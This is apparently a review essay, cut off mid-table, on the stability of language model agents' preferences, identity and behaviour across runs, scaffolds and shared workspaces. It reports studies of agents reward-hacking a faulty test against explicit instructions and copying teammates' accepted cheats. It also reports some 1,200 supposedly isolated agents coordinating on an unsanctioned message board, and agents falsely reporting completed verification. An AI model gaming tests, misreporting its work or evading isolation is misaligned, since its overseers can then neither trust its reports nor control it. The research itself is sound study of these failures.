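Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, examined the theorems people cite for this argument and found that none supports it as stated. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that an agent can be represented as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms, but it doesn't concern avoidable losses. Dutch book arguments do concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain only an agent's degrees of belief. The complete class theorem deals with dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are transitive (they don't go in circles) and complete.

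Thornley attacks the completeness axiom, which requires that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. You might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album. If you were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer the egg. If you still have no preference, you have what philosophers call a preferential gap.

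An agent with such a gap can avoid being exploited through it by never choosing an option that it likes less than one it has already turned down. Without this policy, an agent holding the egg and a dollar might swap them for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, and end up a dollar worse off. An agent that follows the policy refuses the second swap, because it has already given up the egg with the dollar. Thornley shows that if the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades on offer, this policy never makes it act against a preference. Such an agent avoids every money pump aimed at its incomplete preferences, even though it does not maximize expected utility.

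Defenders replied that Thornley's definition of a coherence theorem was too strict. They would count any theorem showing that an agent that avoids some kind of loss can be viewed as consistent in some way. Wentworth had already conceded that neither the assumptions nor the conclusions of the coherence theorems quite fit real agents. He had also pointed to a weaker result, compatible with Thornley's objection, in which an agent with internal state avoids dominated strategies while balancing several utility functions that it never merges into one. There is real pressure on agents to avoid circular choices, but that pressure alone does not produce an agent with one fixed goal.

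The LessWrong user DragonGod, reviewing Wentworth's post, observed that these theorems treat preferences as static and independent of the path the agent took. They therefore can't show that a long-running agent's preferences will stay the same. Thornley's protective policy also depends on the agent remembering what it turned down, because the second swap looks harmless if a summary of the transcript leaves out the first.

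### Measuring the preferences of language models

Researchers can ask models what they prefer and look for contradictions. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Utility Engineering* with 23 models and 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from "You receive a pet parrot" to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. For each question, the model had to choose between two outcomes by replying "A" or "B". The researchers repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options to estimate the probability that the model picks one outcome over the other. Since 500 outcomes make about 125,000 pairs, they used an algorithm to select the most informative pairs to ask about.

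They then tried to explain all of a model's choices with one set of numbers. Each outcome $x$ has an average utility $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$, which allows for wavering. The predicted probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ depends on the gap between their averages, $d = \mu_x - \mu_y$, relative to their combined spread, $s = \sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}$:

$$\text{chance of choosing } x = \Phi(d/s).$$

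$\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are one unit apart and both variances are 1, the model should pick the outcome with the higher average 76% of the time. A good fit means a single ranking accounts for most of the choices.

The fit improved with scale. Larger models answered more decisively, and their answers depended less on how the question was framed. Their preferences also formed fewer cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. In random sets of three outcomes, the probability of a cycle fell below 1% for the largest models, while coin tosses would produce one 25% of the time.

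Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models. Their data support the claim that larger models rank outcomes more consistently, but it is harder to show that the values do more than reflect the training data. A model that has learned from human writing which outcomes people usually welcome would also rank outcomes consistently, and a larger model would have learned this better. The ranking would then be a trained-in property.

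The method also has trouble separating indifference from a preferential gap, the distinction Thornley draws, because a model that must reply "A" or "B" will give mixed answers in either case. To tell them apart, one would have to improve one option slightly and ask again. Mazeika and colleagues read greater decisiveness as a sign of completeness, though they acknowledge that decisive answers could in principle be arranged at random. The low rate of cycles makes this unlikely for the largest models.

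### From answers to actions

A model that answers questionnaires consistently may still act differently once it has tools. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) makes this argument about a family of tests that includes *Utility Engineering*. It calls the missing premise scaffold-generalization, the assumption that a model's answers about described situations carry over to the behaviour of agents built on it.

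A hypothetical case illustrates the problem. In a questionnaire, the model reads that its developer will replace it tomorrow, that it has access to the company's files, and that it could secretly copy itself. It then has to answer whether it would do so. An agent in the same position would receive a fire-safety policy, office messages about lunch, a folder of deployment instructions, and a cheerful email mentioning tomorrow's update, all jumbled together. Without being asked anything, it would have to notice the update, work out what it meant, and put together an action from many small steps.

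An agent differs from a model answering a questionnaire in four ways. Its input is longer and messier, it can do far more than pick from a list, it gets feedback and adapts over many steps, and its scaffold adds plans and memory that change how it processes information. Any of these differences could change what the system does. Models often change their answers even when a question is reworded without changing its meaning, so the much larger change from a questionnaire to an office full of messages could easily matter.

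The strongest evidence comes from direct comparisons of how models behave in chat and as agents. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite Andriushchenko and colleagues, who found that models which usually refuse harmful requests in chat often carried them out when running as agents. They also cite MacDiarmid and colleagues, who gave a misaligned model standard training from human feedback. The model then behaved well in chat tests but not when acting as an agent. The paper also describes a scaffold that raises a model's score on a number puzzle from about 7% to 74%. This shows that scaffolds affect ability, but it is less relevant because a system can become more able without its preferences changing.

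Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary and leave the question open. They accept that a well-designed questionnaire might be a valid test of a chatbot. For agents, they want testers to prove that a questionnaire works, for instance by checking whether it catches models deliberately trained to misbehave. This doesn't undermine the finding that large models rank outcomes consistently, but it means nobody can infer from the ranking that an agent with a payment tool and a month of notes will act on it.

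### Errors that differ from run to run

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked at behaviour as well as answers. They wanted to know whether models fail in the same way each time, as a system pursuing the wrong goal would, or in a different way each time. They ran the same model on the same task at least 30 times in most experiments and split its error into two parts:

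$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

A model's error consists of bias, which recurs in every run, and variance, which changes from run to run. Its error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, and ranges from 0 (always the same mistake) to 1 (no pattern in the mistakes).

For coding agents, the researchers scored each run by which of a task's tests the code passed. If a task has two tests, one agent might always pass the first and never the second, while another passes each half the time. Both average 50%, but the first agent's incoherence is 0 and the second's is 0.5. On a single test, incoherence equals the pass rate, so an agent that succeeds nine times in ten scores 0.9. A very good agent whose few remaining failures are accidents can therefore have high incoherence.

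The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, the SWE-bench coding tasks, and questions about AI safety. On tasks where models reasoned for longer or took more actions, variance made up a larger share of their errors. Longer tasks also tend to be harder, so the researchers split the runs of each task at the median length and compared the two groups. The longer runs were clearly more incoherent, although both groups were about equally accurate. On one question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every run.

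Model size had a mixed effect on consistency. As the Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, they made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate an optimization procedure step by step, and variance came to account for most of their error as the networks grew. These results count against the idea that scale alone will make agents consistent. But the commercial models date from 2025, so the levels could be quite different now.

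This finding and that of *Utility Engineering* can both be true, though they appear to conflict. Mazeika and colleagues measured one-letter answers to short questions. During a long run, each sampled step becomes part of the input to the next, so a small early difference can make two runs diverge even if the weights contain a stable ranking.

Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That expectation goes somewhat beyond what they measured. Variance between runs shows that outcomes differ, but an agent could still pursue a different aim steadily in each run. Detecting drift requires following one agent through a long run. A small error that always points in the same direction could also do more harm than a large random one.

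The study found that incoherence fell when models had a larger reasoning budget and when several attempts were combined. An agent's developer can build the second method into the scaffold by running the model several times and taking the most common result, which makes consistency an engineered property. This suits actions that the software can hold back until the results have been compared. It is harder to use for a long task in which every step changes the world, because the first attempt will already have taken effect, for example by sending an email, before the second begins.

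## Behaviour nobody specified: agents without a task and agents sharing a workspace

An experimenter can look for emergent behaviour by giving an agent tools and memory but no task. If the agent behaves similarly in every run, the pattern must come from the model or the scaffold, because nobody asked for it.

### Agents told to do what they want

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, built such an agent from a ReAct loop that never finishes. After each response, the software runs the model again with the full history, and the response serves as a private note for the next cycle. The agent can also keep entries in a database and send messages to a human operator, who usually writes only in reply. The system prompt begins by stating that the agent has no external task and can do what it wants.

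Szeider ran six models three times each, for ten cycles per run, and sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. Some agents set themselves a project and worked on it over several cycles, some ran experiments on their own behaviour, and others wrote philosophy about their own nature.

| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Philosophy about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
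| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Some of the projects were quite coherent. One o3 agent started with ant colonies, devised a search algorithm in which simulated ants also mark paths to avoid, and wrote a program to test it. It couldn't run code, so it traced the program in text and found four bugs. A Gemini agent predicted that it would start the next cycle by messaging the operator, but it read its own notes first and recorded the failed prediction as an exciting discovery.

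If each run had drawn its pattern at random in these overall proportions, three or more of the six models would have kept to a single pattern only about 3% of the time. The differences between models are therefore probably real, although Szeider defined the categories from the same runs. The repetition within a model is less impressive, because Szeider set the temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks each token, between 0 and 0.2, and a low temperature makes repeated runs more alike. Temperature can't fully explain the repetition, since Grok ran at zero and still produced all three patterns.

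Szeider had built most of what kept the agents working, but the model chose what to work on, such as ant algorithms or the Ship of Theseus. The software restarted the agent after every response, so the agent could not stop. It also sent the history again each time, so a project begun in cycle 2 was still in the input in cycle 9. The prompt described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose actively what to explore.

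In another of Szeider's tests, each model rated its own experience after the tenth cycle on a scale from 1 (none) to 10 (comparable to a mature human's), working first from its own history and then from histories that other models had written. Grok gave itself 1 with its own history and 9.3 on average with Claude Sonnet's. GPT-5's rating rose less, from 1 to 3.7. The results show that an agent's description of itself can depend heavily on text it inherits, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to identify an agent by asking it what it is. The ratings are not evidence that any model has experiences.

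### Less activity with a plainer scaffold

Agents without a task do much less when the scaffold doesn't push them to act. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave ten models folders modelled on public-service work, such as a city's budget round, with prompts like "Do what you want." In 80.3% of these open-ended runs, the agent wrote no file before it reached the turn or time limit. It usually read the records, and often reread them. Only 18.7% of runs produced a file or a self-chosen task.

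Many of these models were small, and the agents had no way to address a user. In about a third of the runs, they wrote that they needed an instruction. But Claude Sonnet 4, which was in both studies, was active in every run of Szeider's loop and produced something in 32% of runs in the public-service folders. The measures differ, since Szeider looked at all of an agent's text, while Kozachek and Srivastava looked mainly at files and tasks. Even so, much of the apparent drive in Szeider's agents probably came from the restarts and the prompt.

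The share of productive runs also varied more between models than between prompts, ranging from 0% to 90% across models. The models ranked in largely the same order in an almost empty folder (a rank correlation of 0.79), so readiness to act without instructions looks like a fairly stable trait of each model, probably one acquired in training.

### Habits that depend on a notes file

Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, studied persistence across separate runs. Their agent used a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters and could read, write and list files. In each run it proposed a task, solved it and saved a summary for later runs to read.

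The agent solved its own tasks well but chose them poorly. Left alone, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and several programs to recognize perfect and square numbers, all common exercises in training data. Sometimes it proposed the same task again on the next run because it had failed to record finishing it. Prompting it to store the task, the action and the outcome together gave the most varied results. Feedback from a user changed what it proposed next, but the agent didn't save the feedback, so the effect soon wore off.

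The agent also failed a simple test of identifiability. It ran in the folder that held its own source code and could answer questions about "the agent" in those files, but when asked about itself, it did not connect the code with itself. Nachkov and colleagues report observations without counts, and a larger model might well do better.

### Claude in conversation with itself

The best-known unplanned pattern occurs in conversation, without any files. The 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, which describes the model's testing before release, reports that Anthropic connected two copies of the model with prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90% to 100% of the conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and their own existence. They then expressed profuse gratitude, and by turn 30 most were discussing cosmic unity, often using Sanskrit, emoji or blank space to represent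 silence. The word "consciousness" appeared in all 200 transcripts that Anthropic analysed, 96 times on average, and one transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji.

Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor. An attractor is a state that a system approaches from many starting points and then stays near. Even in automated safety tests that gave the model a specific task or role, about 13% of conversations reached this state within 50 turns. The loop also contributed, because the copies had no way to leave. When Anthropic let them end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, typically before the spiritual stage.

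Anthropic says it did not intentionally train for this behaviour. The essay *The Claude Bliss Attractor* suggests that training left a slight leaning towards such themes in the model's weights, which grows only as the model keeps building on its own output in a conversation. If each reply made a theme 15% stronger than the last, 30 replies would make it about 66 times stronger, so a leaning too weak to notice in one answer could dominate a long exchange.

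Other models have their own end states. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had copies of the same model debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, and converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers representing its content. The debates began close together, but each model's debates ended in a region specific to that model. This also happened when the models weren't assigned sides, and when selected models were run again. The separation score is weaker evidence, because two completely overlapping regions of equal spread would score 2, and four of the eight models scored less. When different models debated, Claude Haiku drew its partners towards its habit of commenting on the conversation, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. A forum post, *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, describes two copies of GPT-5.2 repeatedly redrafting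 a "Growth Contract", similar to GPT-5's projects in Szeider's loop.

Models other than Claude also reach the spiritual end state. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026), Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen models reached it within the first half of a dialogue and stayed there, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5, which also served as the judge. But the state does not reliably persist from one version of a model to the next. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of later tests by Anthropic, lists consciousness as the most common topic for Claude Opus 4, performativity for Opus 4.6 and the conversation itself for Haiku 4.5. According to *Section 7* of the same summary, 55% of Claude Mythos Preview's conversations with itself ended in circular talk about being unable to conclude.

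### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

Agents that share a workspace read one another's text as well as their own. In *OpenLife* (2026), six agents ran for a long period on one Discord chat server. Messages that nobody had prompted in the previous 15 minutes came to dominate, and the agents wrote about increasingly different subjects. The paper attributes this divergence to differences in concerns and behaviour, "not a stable personality".

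Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to test how one agent's conduct affects another's. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. Honest agents therefore failed the faulty test or reported it, while cheating agents wrote code that returned its expected answer.

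When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file containing each teammate's code from the previous round, labelled accepted or rejected. In the first round the file was empty, yet 33% cheated. Vaid calls this first-round cheating spontaneous, but traced the increase to a line in the team instructions saying that any program that passed the visible tests would count as accepted. In the rounds where the file had code in it, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

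Further experiments varied what the agent could read. The figures below come from three experiments on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the agent could read | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| An empty record, with no sentence about acceptance | 6% |
| The sentence about acceptance, with no record | 44% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled accepted | 96% |
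| An accepted cheat, plus a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat after an AI reviewer had judged it, almost always rejecting it | 34% |

The weights and the rule against cheating were the same in every row, so the jump to 96% came from text that any member of the team could read. Inspecting one agent on its own would not have revealed it. The pattern was very stable and nobody had planned it, yet the instructions explicitly prohibited it, so stability and lack of planning do not indicate that a behaviour's designers would want it.

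The habit of cheating largely disappeared once the earlier conversation was no longer in context. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem with an empty record in the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat, and 32% if its first record had been empty.

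Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours without any labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Over three more rounds, cheating rose from 11% to 30% where the planted honest agents stayed silent, but only to 12% where they gave warnings. In smaller teams, a warning in the chat worked much better before the record listed a cheat as accepted. After that, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning, compared with 20% when the cheat carried no label.

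An agent's behaviour also depends on the model's weights. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. This result may not hold in other settings, since Vaid cites Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, who found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat.

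Cheating has also spread among agents when nobody planted an example. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents that shared a library while working on mathematical proofs. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to the library, so agents looking there for good techniques found fraudulent proofs.

Unplanned coordination arose on a larger scale in July 2026, during an OpenAI security evaluation that led to an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another used an unsanctioned shared message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, assigned one another work and developed norms for coordinating it. It is less clear how much the board changed the agents.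 The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Vaid's experiments avoid this selection problem because Vaid controlled which agents saw a cheat.

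## The argument that memory and tools do not make a stable agent

Vaid's agents had the same weights and the same rule against cheating throughout, yet a few lines in a shared file changed what most of them did. Perrier and Bennett argue in their 2025 position paper that this kind of instability comes from the language model itself, and that memory, tools and planning can hide it but not remove it.

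### Premises and conclusion

The paper does not number its steps, but the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. On any theory of agency, an agent must be identifiable, continuous, persistent and consistent.
2. Language models keep no state between calls, choose their words partly at random, react strongly to wording, and have contact with the world only through text.
3. These traits can undermine all four conditions.
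4. Memory, tools and planning modules all rely on text going into the model and text coming out, so the traits remain.
5. Therefore, nothing guarantees that a language model agent will meet the conditions, however elaborate its scaffold.

Perrier and Bennett don't oppose using such agents, but they want people to stop treating them as "normal" agents and to measure how stable they are before, during and after deployment. In their view, normal agents have a firmer basis for their identity. People have a body and a unified mind, corporations have the law, and conventional programs have fixed code.

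### The four traits

Perrier and Bennett call the traits pathologies, although they also credit them with making the models so versatile.

- **No stored state.** The model retains nothing from one call to the next. This lets the same weights answer many unrelated requests, but a promise made in one call can affect the next only if the software repeats it.
- **Random sampling.** The same request can produce different answers, so an observer can't easily tell a stable trait of the agent from a chance result.
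- **Sensitivity to wording.** Small changes in a prompt can change the output greatly. Jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards, exploit this. Long inputs cause a related problem, because each addition can reduce the influence of what is already there, such as the description of the agent's role.
- **Contact only through text.** The model never encounters a file or a customer, only tokens that describe them, and the description may be incomplete or misleading.

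Perrier and Bennett compare the last trait to a problem with AIXI, a theoretical learning agent. Researchers first thought AIXI was optimal, meaning that no other agent could do better in one environment without doing worse in another. Later work showed that its performance depended on which universal Turing machine it used, which is in effect the language in which AIXI describes the world. Natural language might affect a language model agent similarly.

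### What each addition improves

The paper starts with a bare model and adds one part at a time. Suppose a user wants a coding agent that never edits the test files.

When a model is used alone, each call is a single request and a single reply. Nothing in that exchange distinguishes the agent from the model, the user's prompt or the environment the text describes, so the agent can't even be identified. Repeating the request may produce a different reply. Perrier and Bennett acknowledge that real agents have more than the model alone.

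Adding context means resending the conversation, or a summary of it, with each call. The user's rule now reaches the model every time, and the model's replies become more coherent. But continuity depends on how a person or program edits the history, and a careless summary can omit or reverse a decision.

External memory can carry the rule over to the next day's run. This helps with persistence but doesn't guarantee it, since the software may retrieve the wrong note, or the model may read the right one and contradict it. Memory also makes agents harder to identify, because several agents can share notes and one agent can switch between memory stores.

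Tools let the agent act. Their fixed formats make its behaviour more predictable, and the log of tool calls partly records what it did. But tools do not ensure that the agent acts consistently, because the same instruction can lead to a different tool call in another context, and hostile text on a web page can cause the model to misuse a tool. Agents that share tools are also harder to tell apart.

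Planning modules make the reasoning more systematic, and Perrier and Bennett acknowledge their "impressive gains in reliability". But the plan is also text, and a model may write that a step is done when it isn't, whereas a conventional program updates a variable after each step. Similarly, Kimi K3 has mistakenly reported that it verified every requirement. A plan therefore doesn't ensure that the agent will follow it.

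### The whole system does have state

The argument is weakest on state. The model has no state between calls, but the agent also includes the files and software around the model. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) treats the agent as a machine whose state in round $r$, $S_r$, has five parts: what the user wants, the conversation so far, the memory, the available tools and the surroundings, such as files and databases. Each pass through the tool-use loop produces the next state, $S_{r+1}$. A computer works similarly, with a processor that acts on whatever the memory supplies.

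Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, proved that a language model with external memory can run any program. The proof uses a universal Turing machine, a simple device that can carry out any computation by reading and writing symbols on an unlimited tape. Schuurmans chose one with 15 internal states and two symbols, and wrote a short prompt for each state. At each step, the software inserts the current symbol into the prompt. The model replies with the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state, and simple pattern-matching code stores the result. Only 29 different prompts can occur. Schuurmans tried all of them on Google's Flan-U-PaLM at temperature zero, and the model answered every one correctly with no change to its weights. As long as it keeps giving those answers, the system can compute indefinitely without an error.

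Schuurmans got a model with files to maintain its state perfectly by reducing the model's job to 29 prompts. Some other models failed, and even Flan-U-PaLM could not reliably handle an instruction of the form "if this, then that, otherwise something else". *Memory makes computation universal, remember?* (2024) identifies a state that the system can keep updating and reliable access to its history as the general requirements for universal computation. Reliable access is the difficult one for a coding agent. Its inputs are too varied for anyone to check them all, and the model can read "leave the test file alone" and edit the file anyway, whereas a processor executes whatever instruction it fetches.

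Perrier and Bennett have since revised this part of their view. In *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026), they define a state for the scaffold and ask whether all parts of an agent's identity are active at the moment it acts.

### Engineers can remove the randomness

Random sampling is also less fundamental than the argument suggests. In an example from Hydari and Iqbal, a customer-service agent is about to look up an order (64%), escalate the case (20%), ask a question (14%) or deny the request (2%). Sampling could select any of these, and the choice could change whether the customer gets a refund. Software that always takes the most probable option would look up the order every time. Even sampling is repeatable, because the random numbers come from a deterministic algorithm. The output in round $r$ is

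$$Y_r = D_\lambda\big(P_\theta(\cdot \mid S_r),\, R_r\big),$$

where $P_\theta$ gives the model's probabilities, $D_\lambda$ is the selection procedure with its settings, and $R_r$ is the current state of the random number generator. If all of these are the same and the hardware does the arithmetic in the same way, the output is the same.

In practice the arithmetic varies. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from Thinking Machines Lab, describes a test in which a Qwen model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and gave 80 different replies. The replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". They differed because servers process several users' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Rounding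 then makes the totals differ slightly, which can change the token the model picks when two are almost equally probable.

The researchers rewrote the operations so that the order no longer depended on other users, and all 1,000 replies were identical. The change slowed a test job from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building the method into SGLang, widely used open-source software for running models.

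Determinism guarantees identical output only for identical input, which a working agent seldom gets because web pages, databases and the time of day change between runs. A deterministic agent could also respond differently to two wordings of the same request. It could produce incompatible plans for "tidy this module" and "clean up this module", and it would produce the same incompatible plans on every run.

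### Wording still matters

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on GAIA and on τ-bench, which simulates customer service. They ran each task five times at temperature zero, except that reasoning models kept their default settings. If an agent succeeds at task $t$ in a share $\hat{p}_t$ of its runs, its outcome consistency on that task is

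$$(2\hat{p}_t - 1)^2.$$

An agent's outcome consistency score is 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, but only 0.36 if it succeeds four times out of five. Scores were low for all the models. The agents tended to choose similar types of action from run to run, but in a different order. Overall reliability, which also includes robustness and how well an agent predicts its own failures, improved only slightly over 24 months, even though accuracy rose substantially.

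Rabanser and colleagues also reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. Many models then succeeded less often, though most of the newest showed modest improvement. Most of the agents coped well with simulated faults such as failed tool calls, so general fragility does not fully explain their sensitivity to wording. Each benchmark used only one scaffold, and another might give different results. Even so, of the four traits, sensitivity to wording is the one with the strongest evidence of a continuing threat to stability.

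### Replies to two objections

Perrier and Bennett consider the objection that none of this is unique to language models. Weights preserve information much as memory does, and models usually give sensible answers. They reply that nobody can say exactly where a model stores a particular memory, that what the model recalls may be false, and that its reliability is easy to undermine. The first point is weak, since nobody can locate most memories in a human brain either. The other two are stronger, but they are matters of degree.

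The other objection is that identity doesn't matter as long as the system works, and that people and companies also vary without losing their status as agents. Perrier and Bennett call the effect of the traits "largely an empirical question", accept that it may matter little in some cases, and allow that future models may have state built in. They are concerned with complex, high-stakes planning. They agree that people and companies vary, but say that a person persists however others describe them, and a company persists through reliable legal practices.

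The comparison with companies also weakens the argument. A company's identity is largely engineered. Registration, contracts and rules about who may sign keep it bound by its commitments when its staff change. An operator can similarly give an agent an account, fixed permissions and a log.

Philosophers also disagree about what makes someone the same person over time. According to one mainstream view, a person persists through psychological continuity, provided that the right causal process maintains it. *Against Coercion* (2026) extends this view to digital agents. Others think that persistence depends on the body. On the psychological view, an agent's notes could help preserve its identity if they actually governed its later behaviour.

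### The conjectured trade-off

Perrier and Bennett conjecture that stability necessarily trades off against versatility, so a more rigid system will be more identifiable, continuous and consistent, but less expressive and general. They compare this to the bias–variance trade-off in statistics, where a simpler model gives steadier estimates but may miss real patterns. They do not prove the conjecture, which matters because they also say that scaffolding cannot eliminate the four traits without sacrificing versatility, and a list of ways in which agents can fail is not enough to support that claim.

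Ordinary computers are a counterexample to the broadest version of the conjecture, since they are repeatable and can run any program. Thinking Machines Lab's fix made the model slower but no less versatile. The conjecture seems to confuse variation between runs on the same input with variation between replies to different inputs. The model's versatility comes from the second kind, so engineers can remove the first without limiting what the model can do.

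A narrower version of the argument is more plausible. A model has to react to a single word to distinguish "delete the logs" from "don't delete the logs", and it is hard to stay that sensitive while ignoring every rewording that doesn't change the meaning. It isn't impossible, though, and people do it fairly well.

The evidence is mixed. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent between runs as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a problem. That fits the conjecture. But larger models were generally more robust, and reasoning models were generally more reliable than models without reasoning. At least some forms of stability can therefore increase with ability.

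### "Not guaranteed" is not "cannot arise"

Perrier and Bennett say in one place that the identity conditions are "no longer guaranteed to be satisfied", and in another, more strongly, that the agents suffer from "irreducible uncertainty". They show only how each design could fail, which supports the weaker claim that stability is not guaranteed. An agent without that guarantee might still follow the same rule in every run for a year, and it would then have persisted. To show that stability cannot arise, they would have to show that every combination of model and scaffold fails.

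*The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) raises the same worry more carefully. It argues that anyone who claims a stateless system can be the same conversation partner over time must explain how corrections, priorities and boundaries constrain its later behavior.

Some rules can be enforced by checks that run outside the model, so the premise that scaffolding works only through the model's text is not always true. If a hook rejects every edit to a test file, the edit fails regardless of what the model writes or how it interprets the rule. But the hook blocks only the actions it checks, and an agent with access to the command line might change the file another way. A goal such as "keep this module easy to maintain" is also much harder to turn into a check.

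The argument is therefore a good reason to test agents for stability, but not to expect that they will always fail. *Agent Identity Evals* (2025), by the same authors, sets out to do this testing.

### Agents that maintain themselves

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) give a different reason for denying that language models are autonomous agents: the models do not maintain themselves. Barandiaran and Almendros draw on embodied theories of mind, which hold that thinking depends on a living body acting in its surroundings, and set three conditions for agency.

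- **Individuality:** the system produces or at least sustains itself, and in doing so separates itself from its environment.
- **Normativity:** because the system could break down, some things are good or bad for it, and its norms come from this.
- **Interactional asymmetry:** the system is the source of its actions and regulates its dealings with the environment according to its own norms.

A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. Its metabolism builds the membrane that separates it from the water. This process makes sugar good for the bacterium and poison bad, and it moves accordingly. In people, a network of habits can play the same role as metabolism. For example, a philosopher struggling to write a good paper is maintaining an identity as a philosopher.

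Barandiaran and Almendros argue that ChatGPT fails the test because people maintain it, its goals come from training, and it acts only in response to a prompt. They compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to regain his agency. They concede that a scaffold can partly supply interactional asymmetry, because the model then writes some of the text it responds to next. But they hold that the model still lacks individuality and norms of its own.

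The conclusion depends heavily on how agency is defined. Barandiaran and Almendros acknowledge that a language model could easily count as an agent on theories that treat the mind as information processing. They also observe that models never notice their mistakes unless someone prompts them. That evidence is weaker now that coding agents rerun tests and fix their own errors, though the standard of success still comes from the tests and the user.

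Their conditions also test whether a system maintains itself, not whether its behavior is stable. An agent that followed every rule for ten years would fail them if engineers kept it running, while a bacterium passes even if it dies within the hour. An operator therefore can't use the argument to predict whether a coding agent will behave tomorrow as it does today. The argument does give a reason to doubt that stability will emerge. An organism keeps rebuilding what holds it together, but a notes file doesn't repair itself. If someone deletes a rule from the file, the agent may carry on without it, unless an engineer has provided a backup or training has taught the model to check.

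### The Cartesian cut

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) also compares language model agents with living things, but treats the difference as a matter of design. The "cut" is the boundary between the learned model and the engineered runtime, which is roughly the scaffold. The name alludes to Descartes's division between mind and body. The runtime controls memory, permissions, retries and stopping. The model receives information about these only if the runtime puts it into text, and it can act only by writing text that the runtime can interpret.

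Nervous systems have no such boundary. Fast circuits in the spinal cord and brainstem stabilize posture and breathing, while loops through the basal ganglia help choose between competing actions. The cerebellum uses errors to correct movement. The cortex adds predictions that influence these older circuits without replacing them. Each layer has its own internal state and learns from the results of action, and the brain's predictions exist because they improve control. Developers build language model agents in the opposite order, first training a model to predict text and then adding the means of control.

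One drawback of the cut is that seemingly trivial changes to a prompt or tool description can change what the agent does. Another is that the runtime may never receive information such as the model's degree of confidence, because someone has to think of expressing it in text. The earlier comparisons of scaffolds only partly support the first point, since the choice of scaffold made a large difference for Claude on hard command-line tasks but very little on bug repair. A major benefit of the cut is that developers can log actions, restrict tools and block commands at the boundary without retraining the model.

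The paper describes three ways to design a system around this boundary.

| Design | Where control lies | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
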